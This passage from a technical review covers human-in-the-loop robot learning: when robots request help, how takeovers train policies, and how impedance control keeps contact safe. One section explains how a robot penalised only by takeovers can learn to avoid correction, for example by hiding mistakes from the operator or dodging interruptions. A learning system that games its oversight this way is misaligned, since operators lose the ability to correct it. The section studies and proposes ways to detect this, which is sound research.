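Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use those actions to adjust the robot's uncertainty during the run. Their method, ConformalDAgger, puts an interval around each action that the policy predicts. When the expert supplies an action, the program checks whether it lies inside the interval. If q is how far the interval extends on one side, the update is

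q ← q + (γ/p) · (err − α) · obs

Here err is 1 for a miss and 0 for a hit, α is the target miss rate, γ is the step size, and p is the probability of receiving a label at that step. If no label arrives, obs is 0 and the interval stays the same.

With α = 0.1, γ = 0.05 and p = 0.1, the factor γ/p is 0.5. An observed miss widens the interval by 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, and an observed hit narrows it by 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. One miss widens the interval as much as nine hits narrow it, so the width stays level when one label in ten is a miss. Dividing by p makes each label count for the ten steps it represents. When the interval becomes too wide, the robot asks for help.

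Zhao and colleagues state a limit on how far the actual miss rate can be from α. For a constant step size and label probability, it is

|miss rate − α| ≤ (B + γ/p) / (γT)

where B is the largest possible error and T the number of steps. If B = 1, the right-hand side is 30/T in this example. After 200 steps, the miss rate could still be as high as 0.25, and it takes 3,000 steps to guarantee a rate within 0.01 of the target. The algorithm resets the intervals at the start of each round, and a round in the simulations consisted of two runs of at most 100 steps. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that robots work over limited periods, while their guarantee concerns the long run.

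This limit holds only on average over the possible patterns of labels, although the paper words it as if it applied to every run. A single run can exceed it. Over 50 steps, the limit allows a miss rate of at most 0.7, but there is a 0.5% chance that no label arrives in that time. The interval then never changes, and if it was too narrow at the start, every step can be a miss.

The proof also assumes that, in a given state, the robot is as likely to receive a label when it is right as when it is wrong. An operator who steps in only when she sees a mistake violates this assumption. Her labels are mostly misses, so the interval grows too wide and the robot asks too often. This is safer than asking too rarely, but it tries her patience. Even a correct miss rate means only that the expert's action usually lies somewhere inside the interval, so the robot's own action may still be unsafe.

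In a simulated task, a robot moved a cup to a goal, and the expert switched to a different goal in one of the later rounds. Before the switch, the expert supplied about 20% of the actions. In the round of the switch, the expert supplied about 60% under ConformalDAgger and about 30% under EnsembleDAgger. ConformalDAgger's miss rate peaked at 0.4 and later settled at about 0.2, while EnsembleDAgger's peaked at 1.0 and settled at about 0.4. The two methods performed about equally well when the expert kept the same goal or when only the robot's starting position changed.

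The researchers then used 50 demonstrations to teach a real arm to wipe a line off a whiteboard with straight strokes, before the expert switched to a zigzag. ConformalDAgger requested more help, and its retrained policy produced a clearer zigzag than those of EnsembleDAgger and SafeDAgger. But the interface also prompted the expert for a correction at random, with 20% probability, so labels kept arriving even when the robot's uncertainty was low. Without those labels, a robot with low uncertainty would continue with straight strokes until the expert intervened unprompted.

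### Several right answers

A robot that relies on an ensemble of networks can also ask for help unnecessarily when a task has more than one solution. If half the demonstrators carried the cup to the left of a lamp and half to the right, one network may plan a path to the left and another to the right. Both plans are fine, but the variance between them is high, so the robot asks for help. If engineers raise the variance threshold to prevent this, the robot may miss real trouble.

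*Diff-DAgger* (Lee, Kang and Kuo, 2024) uses a single diffusion policy and tests that policy's own output. The program adds noise to the planned movement and measures how accurately the network identifies that noise. The network is accurate for movements like those in its training data, whether they go left or right. The robot asks for help when the error is larger than for 99% of the training examples, typically at two consecutive checks.

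The researchers ran partly trained policies without help and recorded whether each gate would have triggered a request for it. In a block-pushing task with two experts who preferred opposite directions, Diff-DAgger flagged all the failing runs and left 52% of the successful ones unflagged. EnsembleDAgger flagged only 29% of the failing runs, and ThriftyDAgger 58%. In a charger-plugging task, Diff-DAgger flagged 68% of the failing runs, compared with 22% for EnsembleDAgger and 26% for ThriftyDAgger. After training on the help it had requested, Diff-DAgger's policy plugged in the charger in 84% of attempts. Behaviour cloning with the same number of demonstrations succeeded in 49%, and the two ensemble methods did worse.

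These percentages count an alarm at any point in a failing run, including one that comes too late. In one of the plugging runs that Lee and colleagues show, the charger slipped in the gripper and Diff-DAgger raised an alarm at 9.1 seconds. ThriftyDAgger raised one at 14.7 seconds, after the robot had dropped the charger. EnsembleDAgger never raised one, and the run ended at the 25-second time limit.

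### Leaving the expert's usual path

*TubeDAgger* (Lemmel, Kranzl et al., 2025) decides from the robot's state, without judging the policy. Before training, it runs the expert from many starting points and encloses the states the expert reaches at each moment in an ellipsoid. The ellipsoids form a tube through time. The expert takes over when the robot gets too close to the tube's wall, for example at 80% of the radius, and hands back control when the robot returns to 50%. The policy may act quite differently from the expert as long as the robot stays inside the tube.

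On four simulated tasks, TubeDAgger generally needed the fewest switches before the policy solved the task, but the paper gives two conflicting sets of counts. For the four-legged "ant", one table lists 186.5 switches and another lists 10. TubeDAgger's policies also scored somewhat lower on two tasks. On the "half-cheetah", their typical reward was 9,135, compared with 10,790 for EnsembleDAgger.

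The method has to track how far into the run the robot is. If the cup arm waits five seconds for someone to pass, it will be behind schedule but still on the correct path, and the gate may call the expert unnecessarily. A tube built from the arm's positions at the old shelf includes the path that now ends in a collision, so the arm could hit the raised shelf while staying close to the tube's centre.

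### Watching the task's progress

*Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a large pretrained model to estimate task progress, on a scale from 0 to 1, from the camera images and the written instruction. The robot requests help if progress falls almost steadily over 75 steps by at least 0.05, as it might after the robot drops a cup. It also requests help if progress shows no upward trend over 225 steps, as might happen when the gripper keeps missing the cup. Because the model does not depend on the policy, nobody has to recalibrate the gate after each policy update.

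There is a tradeoff between the gate's accuracy and its speed. Li and colleagues measured accuracy as the average of the share of failing runs flagged and the share of successful runs left alone. On one simulated task, raising this average from 0.80 to 0.95 delayed the typical alarm in a failing run from 18% to 39% of the time limit.

They used identical settings on four tasks with a real robot arm, and a human expert supplied the corrections. The table gives each policy's success rate without human help, after two rounds of training.

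| Task | Before | Reward-DAgger | ThriftyDAgger | Diff-DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack a block | 65% | 80% | 55% | 70% |
| Put a marker in a cup | 20% | 40% | 25% | 40% |
| Move bread to a bowl | 35% | 45% | 50% | 30% |
| Empty a basket | 75% | 90% | 80% | 80% |

Each figure comes from 20 runs, so a difference of five percentage points amounts to a single run. Only Reward-DAgger improved on all four tasks in both rounds, which is more persuasive than any one comparison. ThriftyDAgger does much worse here than in its developers' own study, and the developers of a rival method ran the tests in both later comparisons.

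Li and colleagues concede that their gate reacts only after evidence of failure appears. The robot can miss grasps repeatedly for several seconds before the gate responds, and neither check works until its window is full. They consider the gate a poor fit for high-risk settings. With the cup arm, the cup may already be on the floor by the time the progress score falls.

### The human as a safeguard

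Most experiments with robot-gated methods, at least those in simulation, used a program as the expert. A program responds immediately and never misses a request. ConformalDAgger also assumes that the expert is certain to answer every request. The results therefore show how well a gate times its requests, but give little evidence about whether a real person could respond in time.

HG-DAgger requires an expert who reacts quickly but does not specify how quickly. The reaction time needed depends on the robot. Suppose the cup arm moves at 25 cm per second and the operator needs one second to notice a problem, decide what to do and take control. The cup travels 25 cm in that time. If trouble first becomes visible when the cup is 5 cm from the shelf edge, the arm must move no faster than 5 cm per second there. Hagenow and colleagues slowed their robot for this reason, and suggest matching its speed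 to each user's comfortable reaction time.

The headset display of Jiang and colleagues warns the operator early, but its 1.5-second preview can be half a second old, so a newly planned collision may appear only one second before it would happen. That leaves no margin for an operator who needs one second to react. People may also wait before acting on what they see, and faster reactions would not prevent the late takeovers that Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded.

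Operators find it harder to stay attentive as the robot gets better. In TIDE's screwdriver task, the operator had about 48 seconds of work in more than 20 minutes of watching. In the vinyl task of Hagenow and colleagues, people gave input for about an eighth of the time, and the researchers suggest that operators could use the rest for a second task or robot. This would save labour, but an operator who is sorting parts will take longer to notice a cup heading for the shelf. A human-gated system can't distinguish an operator who approves of the robot's movements from one who has stopped watching, because neither sends it any input.

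Too much involvement is also a problem because, as Zhang and Cho note, constant labelling quickly exhausts a human operator. Robot gating relieves her of the labelling and the watching, as long as she can trust the gate. Diff-DAgger's gate caught 68% of failures in the plugging task. If a policy failed in half its runs, a gate with that catch rate would let 16 out of 100 runs fail without a warning. She could catch some of those by watching every run, but then the gate would not save her any attention.

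With several robots, requests for help can overlap. If each robot independently needs the operator 10% of the time, at least two of three robots need her at once about 3% of the time. With ten robots, that rises to 26%. Hoque and colleagues showed that people can manage three simulated robots alongside another task when requests are well timed, but we can't tell from their study what happens when a real arm has to wait for help while holding something fragile.

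The robot's behavior while it waits can matter more than who called for the takeover. The cup arm can usually stop and hold still, which gives a slow operator as much time as she needs. A car in traffic can't do that safely, and neither can an arm that is already losing its grip on the cup. In those cases, the request has to come early enough to cover the operator's reaction time, including any time she needs to finish with another robot.

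## How are takeovers used to train neural network policies?

When the operator takes over and lifts the cup clear of the raised shelf, a training program can teach the network to copy her lift. It can also treat the robot's low approach as a mistake, because that approach made her step in. Or it can train the network to prefer her action to the one the robot was about to take. This last option requires the least of her, since her lift only has to be better than the robot's plan. *ROVE* cites action preference optimization as an example of this kind of training.

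A policy that copies the operator is unlikely to outperform her, whereas one that learns only to avoid takeovers may outperform her or may just make mistakes that are harder for her to notice.

### Copying some actions more than others

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, present Sirius, a system that trains by copying but gives each recorded action a weight. It sorts the actions into four groups: demonstrations, human actions during takeovers, the last 15 robot actions before each takeover, and all other robot actions. The weight of an action is

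w = (share its group should have in training) / (share its group has in the recordings)

Takeovers make up half of the training. The 15 actions before each takeover get a weight of zero, because the operator took about two seconds to react and the robot was probably already going wrong during that time. Demonstrations keep their natural share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest.

For example, the recordings might consist of 20% demonstrations, 6% takeovers, 4% actions just before takeovers and 70% other robot actions. Each takeover action then has a weight of 0.5/0.06, or about 8.3. Each of the other robot actions has a weight of 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43.

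The researchers tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two tasks with a real arm, inserting gears and packing a coffee pod. They ran three rounds of correction and retraining. Each round lasted until the operator had supplied a third as many corrective actions as the original demonstrations contained. Sirius improved the success rate over the best earlier methods by 8% in simulation and 27% on the real arm. The real-arm figure is a rough estimate because it comes from one trained policy per method, 32 trials each and a single operator.

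The policy succeeded most often when takeovers made up half of the training. With a smaller share, it made too little use of the corrections, and with a larger one, it saw too little variety. The researchers also found that they could delete most of the recordings. In one simulated task, they kept only the 500 runs with the most human intervention out of more than 3,000, and the policy did at least as well and trained about twice as fast.

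Giving a bad action a weight of zero removes it from training but doesn't train the policy to avoid it. The two-second cutoff is also crude because it ignores when the operator noticed the problem. Sirius discards two seconds of good actions if the operator uses a preview and takes over before anything goes wrong. If she takes four seconds to react, it still trains the policy to copy the first two seconds of the mistake.

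### Treating the takeover as a penalty

*RLIF* trains the policy using the timing of takeovers and doesn't need the operator's actions to be good. The robot's last action before a takeover gets a reward of −1, and every other action gets 0. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for the policy with the highest total reward, which is the one with the fewest takeovers.

The penalty also affects earlier actions, because the algorithm judges each action by the rewards that follow it, counting later rewards less. With a discount of 10% per step, an action ten steps before the penalized one has a value of about −0.35 if it leads to that action. The robot can therefore learn to carry the cup higher from the start. *RLIF* gives the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. Copying her would teach the car to brake hard rather than avoid the situation.

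In a simulated pen-turning task, the expert program that made the corrections succeeded only about 10% of the time. RLIF's policy still reached 64% success, compared with 29% for HG-DAgger, which copies the expert's corrections. A separate value function decided when the expert stepped in, so good timing made up for poor corrections. When the expert stepped in at random instead, RLIF reached only 28%.

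With a real arm and a human operator, RLIF learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, using camera images. It reached a 100% success rate after six rounds, which took 20 minutes including resets and computation. It also learned to unfold a cloth, with a 95% success rate after seven rounds.

*RLIF* proves a bound on how far the learned policy can fall short of the best one. The bound depends on the better of two policies, the one the operator follows when she acts and the one she uses to judge the robot. The corresponding bound for DAgger depends only on how she acts. An operator who steers badly but recognizes a good placement can therefore still train the robot well. The proof assumes that she would not interrupt her own way of doing the task, and that she is more likely than not to step in when the robot's action is clearly worse than hers.

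### Rewarding the finished task

A reward for completing the task trains the robot to do more than avoid takeovers. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents HIL-SERL, which combines this reward with human corrections. HIL-SERL stores demonstrations and takeovers in replay buffers, or collections of past experience. Its algorithm is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. A component called the critic estimates how much reward each action will lead to, and the policy learns to choose actions with high estimates.

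In the cup task, the reward might be 1 for a cup on the shelf, with a discount of 1% per step. If the operator's lift leads to success 20 steps later, its value is about 0.82. If the robot finds a lift that takes 10 steps, its value is about 0.90, and the policy learns to prefer the faster lift even though nobody demonstrated it. Pushing the cup against the shelf edge until time runs out has a value of zero.

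Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning while Deploying*, say this line of work has produced methods that learn difficult manipulation tasks quickly on real robots, but that train a separate policy for each task from scratch. A newer method, *ReF-HIL* (2026), shapes the critic around the human's actions to learn more from each correction. *ReF-HIL* compares the method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, each starting from 20 successful demonstrations.

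RECAP applies reinforcement learning to a large pretrained policy. It comes from *π\*0.6* (2025), which trains a value function alongside a vision-language-action model. The value function estimates how well the run will go from each situation. RECAP uses it to calculate the advantage of each short sequence of actions:

advantage = reward during the sequence + value afterwards − value before

With a reward of −1 per step, the value is roughly minus the number of steps still needed. Suppose the cup is 60 steps from the shelf, and after 16 steps it is 40 steps away. The advantage is −16 − 40 + 60 = 4, so the arm did better than expected. If the arm spends those 16 steps pushing against the shelf edge and the cup is still 60 steps away, the advantage is −16.

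RECAP reduces each advantage to a label, "good" or "bad", and trains the policy to produce actions that match a given label. The policy can then learn from both kinds of action, and at run time the robot gives it the "good" label. This resembles learning from preferences, except that the value function makes the comparison. The program can also exaggerate the difference between the policy's good and bad actions, but *π\*0.6* warns that doing this too strongly leads to aggressive behaviour, which is a concern for an arm working next to a person.

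*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies a weakness in how RECAP estimates value. The recordings mix actions from old policies, the current policy and people, so the estimates measure how well that mixture performs. Suppose the arm often jams the cup against the shelf and can free it only 10% of the time, but the operator always frees it when the arm can't. Every jam in the recordings then ends in success, so the value function rates jams as harmless, and training does little to teach the policy to avoid them.

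ALOE estimates what would follow if the current policy chose the next actions. It trains several critics and uses their lowest estimate to avoid overrating actions with little data behind them. ALOE had the highest success rate on all four real-world tasks, with 60 trials per task. In a phone assembly task, RECAP sometimes assigned credit for closing the gripper on nothing, while ALOE favoured approaching and grasping the part.

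### Learning across a fleet

One robot may meet a particular problem only once a month, but a fleet can pool its experience. Wang and colleagues trained one policy on 16 two-armed robots that did eight tasks. Four tasks involved restocking groceries, and the other four, such as making tea or packing shoes, took three to five minutes each. The system adds takeovers to the same pool as the robots' own actions and rewards both only if the run succeeds. Every method had four hours of online training, or about 60 robot-hours. The scores are averages for each group of tasks.

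| Training | Grocery tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| HG-DAgger | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Wang and colleagues, before online training | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Wang and colleagues, after online training | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The gain is largest on the long tasks, where training has to credit actions for a success that comes minutes later. HG-DAgger scored lower at making tea than the policy trained on demonstrations alone, 0.60 compared with 0.64. Wang and colleagues suggest this was because people's corrections were too inconsistent and covered too few situations.

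The scores for the long tasks are averages over the steps, with half a point for a step that needed a retry, not the share of runs that succeeded from start to finish. If a task has six steps and each independently succeeds 91% of the time, the whole task succeeds about 57% of the time. Wang and colleagues say that their method does not explicitly model safety during execution. A robot that breaks a cup gets a reward of zero, the same as one that runs out of time.

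*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) uses human takeovers only to train an initial policy, along with demonstrations. Up to 96 robots then improve that policy from their own runs. When a run fails, the program takes up to three seconds of recordings from shortly before the end and searches the fleet's successful runs for moments with similar camera images and arm positions. It typically selects the ten best matches. The policy then trains more often on what the successful robots did at those moments, and never copies actions from the failed run.

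On a phone-packaging task, this raised the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3% across 120 trials on two robots that had supplied no training data. People still had to reset the scene and say whether each run had succeeded. The method also requires that some robot has already solved the problem. For example, if no robot in the fleet has put a cup on a raised shelf, the search finds only placements at the old height, and someone has to demonstrate the new one.

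### When corrections are rare

A few corrections have little influence when they are mixed into a large set of recordings. *DexHiL* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured this with a robot hand that learned to pull a tissue from a pack and to pick up a plush toy. Like Sirius, the method gives takeovers half of the training weight. After three rounds, the hand succeeded in 19 of 20 tissue trials and 13 of 20 toy trials. Without the extra weight, it succeeded in 16 tissue trials and 4 toy trials. When the corrections were replaced with the same number of extra demonstrations, it succeeded in 15 tissue trials and 7 toy trials, so on the toy task, corrections without extra weight were less useful than ordinary demonstrations.

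Each correction also took less time to collect, about 3 seconds compared with 10 for a demonstration, and the total human work came to 13 minutes instead of 20. Han and colleagues keep only the part of a run from the last takeover onwards, because runs with several takeovers switch between inconsistent behaviours.

Giving corrections too much weight can make the policy overfit the few corrected situations. To limit this, *FlowDAgger* fills half of each training batch with corrections and half with the robot's own successful actions. It also leaves the large policy unchanged and trains only a small network that steers it.

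This works with policies that turn random noise into movement. In a given situation, each noise input produces a particular movement, so choosing the noise determines what the robot does. The operator supplies only a movement, so FlowDAgger runs the large policy backwards to find the noise that would produce it. The small network then learns which noise to supply in each situation.

The policy makes a movement in several steps, each of which adds a small change to the previous result. Take a simplified step in which a value x becomes x + 0.1 × 2x, and suppose the result is 0.36. Reversing the step means finding the x that satisfies

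x = 0.36 − 0.1 × 2x

FlowDAgger starts with x = 0.36 on the right-hand side and gets 0.288. Substituting each result back in gives 0.3024, then 0.2995, then 0.3001, close to the true answer of 0.3. A cruder method would stop at 0.288. In a simulated assembly task, the unchanged policy succeeded 64% of the time. Policies trained with the cruder method succeeded 59% of the time, and those trained with the repeated calculation succeeded 87% of the time.

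FlowDAgger improved all eight of its real-world tasks with 5 to 20 corrected runs per task. In a toolbox-packing task, ten corrected runs raised the success rate from 13% to 80%, while retraining the whole network on demonstrations reached 63%. The frozen network also helps preserve other skills. After training on a hammering task in simulation, average success on five other tasks fell from 96% to 88% with FlowDAgger and to 2% with full retraining. With FlowDAgger, success on one of those five tasks, pushing an object, fell from 96% to 56% because the small network steers the policy in those tasks too.

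FlowDAgger is limited to movements that the large policy can already produce. It could probably get a cup onto a slightly higher shelf, but if the correction requires a movement far outside the policy's training, FlowDAgger can only find the closest one available.

### When the operator is adjusting

Sirius and DexHiL treat everything the human does during a takeover as worth copying. This is risky with a humanoid robot, because the operator has to line up her whole body and both hands with the robot's before she can help. *ROVE* divides a run with a takeover into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation stage and a recovery stage. During adaptation, even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or briefly continue the robot's mistake. In the paper's experiments, HG-DAgger, which copies all of this, did worse than training on demonstrations alone, and the robot it trained often hesitated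 too.

ROVE's reward is −1 per step, with an extra −500 if the robot fails without help. When an operator takes over, the program applies the −500 at the end of the adaptation stage. Everything before that point, including the operator's hesitation, therefore has a low value, and only the recovery counts as progress.

Recordings from the same situation can end very differently, so ROVE gives more weight to the better outcomes when it fits the value function. Errors where the outcome was better than estimated get a weight of 0.7, and errors where it was worse get 0.3. If half of the runs need another 40 steps and half need another 100, this weighting gives a value of −58, compared with −70 for an ordinary average. ROVE then labels actions good or bad in the same way as RECAP.

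Over three rounds, the success rate at erasing a whiteboard rose from 45% (9 of 20) to 80% (16 of 20), and at putting bread in a toaster from 56.7% (17 of 30) to 86.7% (26 of 30). The value function also learned from 180 videos per task of people doing the work, half of them showing failures. Those videos require no robot time, but recording them is extra work.

### When the operator keeps control too long

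Even a skilful takeover can move the robot far from the states it would reach by itself. The policy then learns what to do on the operator's path, but not how to return to it after drifting a centimetre away.

The simplest remedy is for the expert to hand back control as soon as the arm is out of trouble. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* adds artificial examples around each takeover, with no extra work for the expert. It estimates how far the current policy tends to stray from the expert's path, creates starting positions about that far away, and calculates a smooth movement from each one back to the path.

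The right distance changes as the policy improves. In a simulated task with a three-jointed arm, large distances worked best in the first round of correction, and small ones worked best by the fourth. Using the policy to estimate the distance worked about as well as the best fixed distance, which the researchers could identify only after trying them all. With the estimated distance, the success rate over five rounds averaged 2.8 percentage points higher than with HG-DAgger.

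In a more realistic simulation, where an arm reached for a lever inside a cluttered engine, HG-DAgger's success rate after one round was 57.4%, about the same as without corrections. With the artificial examples, it was 68.8%. A planning program was used in place of a human expert in both tasks, so the results don't show how well the method works with human takeovers. The artificial movements also have to be safe to copy. A straight path back to the operator's movement may be safe in open space but hit the shelf when the cup is next to it.

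### Can a robot learn to avoid being corrected?

If takeovers are the only source of penalties, a robot that never picks up a cup, or that makes its mistakes where the operator can't see them, can earn the same reward as one that places every cup correctly. Training reinforces whatever behaviour leads to fewer takeovers, so this can happen even if the robot doesn't understand that it is being corrected.

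Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied a related problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked whether a learning program would come to avoid or seek interruptions even if it received no penalty for them. They call an agent safely interruptible if it eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, behave differently in this respect. Both estimate the value Q of taking action a in situation s, and they move that estimate towards one of these targets:

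Q-learning: reward + γ · (highest Q of any action in the next situation)

Sarsa: reward + γ · (Q of the action actually taken in the next situation)

Here γ is the discount. Suppose the cup arm can take a short route past a doorway, worth 10, or a longer route, worth 8. In half of the runs, someone in the doorway sends the arm back to the table, which is worth 0. There is no penalty for the interruption, and there is no discount (γ = 1).

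Q-learning values the short route at 10 because continuing past the doorway is still the best action there. Sarsa averages what happened, including the interruptions, and values the same route at 5. A robot using Sarsa therefore switches to the longer route, away from the person who keeps interrupting it.

Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its target uses the action the agent would have chosen itself, not the one imposed on it. These results require a finite set of situations and actions, a separate value for each combination, and interruptions that leave the agent enough chances to explore. They don't automatically carry over to large neural networks trained on a few hours of data.

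The change to Sarsa resembles what Yang and colleagues do in ALOE, although they did it to make the value estimates more accurate. The interruptions in ALOE help the robot, so the bias is in the opposite direction, and a robot that is always rescued can learn to rely on it.

The theorem does not cover RLIF, because RLIF deliberately makes the interruption part of the reward. Choosing Q-learning would not help. In the doorway example, RLIF would penalize the short route in half of the runs and never penalize the longer one. It also would not penalize an arm that stayed at the table, unless the operator stepped in to get it moving. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that takeovers tend to follow a stall, so complete inactivity is a less likely outcome than mistakes that the operator overlooks.

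The simulated lander of Pronovost and colleagues is a clear example of a robot learning to avoid correction without succeeding, because it learned to stay away from the ground. RLIF's trials on a real arm don't show this effect. The researchers measured task success directly, and the robot did insert the peg and unfold the cloth. But an operator can easily see whether a peg is in its hole, so the robot had little opportunity in those tasks to avoid correction without succeeding. In a robot experiment in *ROVE*, moving the penalty from the end of the adaptation stage to the start of the takeover lowered success from 65% to 50%, a difference of only three runs out of 20. The researchers attribute the drop to the operator's hesitation being counted as recovery.

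The number of takeovers is a poor measure of progress by itself. *ARMADA* (2025) reports that its rate of human intervention fell by 23.3 percentage points over two rounds of retraining, compared with 8.8 for Sirius. The drop could mean that the robot improved, that it avoided situations in which people intervene, or that the operator became less strict. Liu and colleagues also tested their policies without human help, which rules out the possibility that the robot avoided takeovers by doing nothing. To detect subtler avoidance, the operator could deliberately ignore one kind of mistake during training, such as cups placed too close to the shelf edge. If that mistake became more common as takeovers became rarer, the robot would be learning which mistakes the operator ignores.

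## What keeps contact safe while a person pushes a moving robot?

Before any of these methods can learn from a push, the arm has to give way without hurting the person pushing it. The operator may keep her hand on the cup arm for several seconds while its motors are running, and a badly designed controller could hurt her even if the task model is perfect.

### A spring and a damper

For one direction of movement, Abu-Dakka and Saveriano (2020), in *Variable impedance control and learning*, write the damped spring of impedance control as

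M·a = K(x̂ − x) − D·v + f

The gripper is at x and should be at x̂. Its velocity is v, its acceleration is a, and f is the external force, such as a push. The stiffness K sets how strongly the motors pull the gripper back toward x̂, the damping D sets how strongly they resist movement, and M is the mass the person feels.

To hold the arm still 4 cm from its planned position, the operator has to push with a force equal to the arm's stiffness, K, times 4 cm. At a stiffness of 600 N/m, that is 24 newtons, about the weight of a 2.4 kg bag. At 1 N/m it is 0.04 newtons, which she would hardly notice. But an arm that soft can't do the task. If a sponge drags on a table with a force of 5 newtons, the stiff arm lags about 8 mm behind its plan, while the soft arm would have to lag 5 metres before it pulled hard enough to move the sponge.

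Many controllers therefore keep the stiffness low while a person guides the arm and high while the arm works alone. Lee and Ott's refinement tube does this by varying the stiffness with the arm's distance from the stored path.

### How a stiffer spring adds energy

A spring with stiffness K that is stretched by a distance e stores ½Ke² of energy. Suppose the operator holds the arm 4 cm off its path, and the controller raises the stiffness from 100 to 600 N/m:

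½ × 600 × 0.04² − ½ × 100 × 0.04² = 0.48 − 0.08 = 0.40 joules

She has not moved, so the extra 0.40 joules did not come from her. If she lets go, an arm with an apparent mass of 5 kg can swing back through its planned position at 0.44 m/s instead of 0.18 m/s, ignoring damping.

Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, derive the general rule. For one direction and a constant mass, the energy V of the arm's motion and its spring changes at the rate

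dV/dt = f·v − D·v² + ½ · (dK/dt) · e²

Here v is the speed relative to the planned movement. The first term is the power the person supplies, and the second is the power damping removes. The third term is positive whenever the stiffness rises while the spring is stretched. If it exceeds the power damping removes, the arm gains energy that the person did not supply.

### Passivity and the energy tank

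A passive robot, like Lee and Ott's, never gives out more energy than it has stored or received, which keeps it stable in contact with anything else that is passive. *On the use of energy tanks for robotic systems* (Califano, Rashad and colleagues, 2022) explains that engineers value this property because they don't have to model the object in advance, and because any robot that is not passive will become unstable in contact with some passive object. People are not strictly passive, because muscles can add energy, so the guarantee limits only what the robot contributes to the contact.

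An energy tank lets the stiffness vary without breaking this rule. The tank is a number in the controller that tracks how much energy the robot may still release. The controller splits the stiffness into a small constant part and an adjustable part. It adds energy to the tank when damping absorbs energy or when a person pushes against the adjustable stiffness, and it subtracts energy when that stiffness pulls the arm back.

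Suppose the tank holds 0.30 joules and must keep at least 0.10, and nearly all of the stiffness is adjustable. Pushing the arm out by 4 cm at 100 N/m adds 0.08 joules, so the controller can use 0.28 joules. Pulling the arm back to the path at 600 N/m would take 0.48 joules. Unless damping refills the tank in time, the tank reaches its minimum while the arm is still 2.6 cm from the path. The controller then removes the adjustable stiffness, which makes the arm soft.

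*A Tank-Based Approach to Impedance Control with Variable Stiffness* (Ferraguti, Secchi and Fantuzzi, 2013) used such a tank for a robot that pushes a needle through layers of tissue. The 2015 version also limits how much energy the tank can hold. Without that limit, a robot could store energy over a long, quiet run and later release it in movements that are unstable in practice, even though the robot still counts as passive.

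An empty tank can ruin the task. In a comparison in *Passivity-Guaranteed Variable Impedance and Compliance Control via Online Parameter Optimization* (2026), pulsing stiffness emptied the tank after about 15 seconds, and the controller could no longer reach the stiffness it was supposed to follow. The paper proposes a method that instead adjusts the arm's apparent mass and needs no tank. Suppose the constant part of the cup arm's stiffness is 10 N/m, as in the 2015 needle robot, and the controller does not compensate for the weight of a 300 g cup. When the tank runs out, the arm sags by about 30 cm and sinks onto the shelf, even though it remains passive.

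Engineers can do without an energy tank by checking the whole stiffness profile before the run, but a person's push changes the movement in ways nobody knows beforehand.

### Choosing the stiffness at every step

*A Passivity-Based Variable Impedance Controller for Incremental Learning of Periodic Interactive Tasks* (Dalle Vedove, Lamon and colleagues, 2024) describes a complete teaching system built around an energy tank. A robot arm hangs from the ceiling and wipes surfaces with a sponge. At any time, a person can take hold of the tool and show the arm a different wiping motion, which it stores as a periodic dynamic movement primitive.

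At every control step, an optimisation program chooses the stiffness that minimises a weighted sum of two errors:

(contact force − desired force)² + (K − desired K)²

The desired force is 5 newtons, which presses the sponge against the surface. The program has to respect these limits:

- The stiffness stays between 1 and 1,000 N/m.
- The force in each direction stays within 40 newtons.
- The tank keeps at least 0.1 joules.
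- Movement draws no more than 1.1 watts from the tank, and rotation has a similar limit of its own.

Without the power limit, a robot could release all the energy in its tank almost at once. An arm that pulls back with 24 newtons can return at only about 4.6 cm per second under this limit, ignoring the energy that damping puts back into the tank. If it moves faster, the program has to lower the stiffness.

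Neither tank limit works while the arm stands still, because a force without movement transfers no energy. If the operator holds the arm still, the tank does not prevent the arm from stiffening against her hand. She has to rely on the 40-newton limit and the gradual rise of the desired stiffness.

That rise depends on a number γ between 0 and 1, called the autonomy level. The desired stiffness for movement is

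1 + γ² × 599 N/m

and the learning rate is (1 − γ)². At γ = 0, the arm is soft and learns from the person. At γ = 1, it works at 600 N/m and learns nothing. At γ = 0.5, the stiffness is about 151 N/m and the learning rate is a quarter of its maximum.

While the arm is moving, γ rises if the following expression is positive and falls if it is negative:

1 − 450e² − 15 × (p − 0.8)

Here e is the sideways distance from the path in metres, and p is the smoothed power flowing into the tank in watts. The last term applies only when p exceeds 0.8. With these settings, distance alone lowers γ only when it exceeds about 4.7 cm. If the operator pushes the stiff arm 4 cm sideways at 2 cm per second, she supplies less than 0.5 watts, so the robot treats her push as a disturbance. The settings suit wiping, where a teacher guides the tool through large, quick movements.

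In the experiment, a person first taught the arm to clean the edge of a table. After a few runs on its own, the arm learned a circular motion on a wooden board and kept wiping when the researchers moved the board. Finally, it learned to polish a metal profile, which required tilting the tool. The arm learned flat motions in about 20 seconds, or four to five demonstrations, but took longer to learn tilting.

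When the arm worked alone, it stayed within 2 mm of its path, and the force was mostly within 5 newtons of the 5-newton target, a range that extends from no contact to twice the intended force. Each new motion overwrites the previous one. The experiment shows that one controller can handle both teaching and working, but it was a single session with no comparison controller, so we can't tell how often the method fails.

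### Recognising a push by its energy

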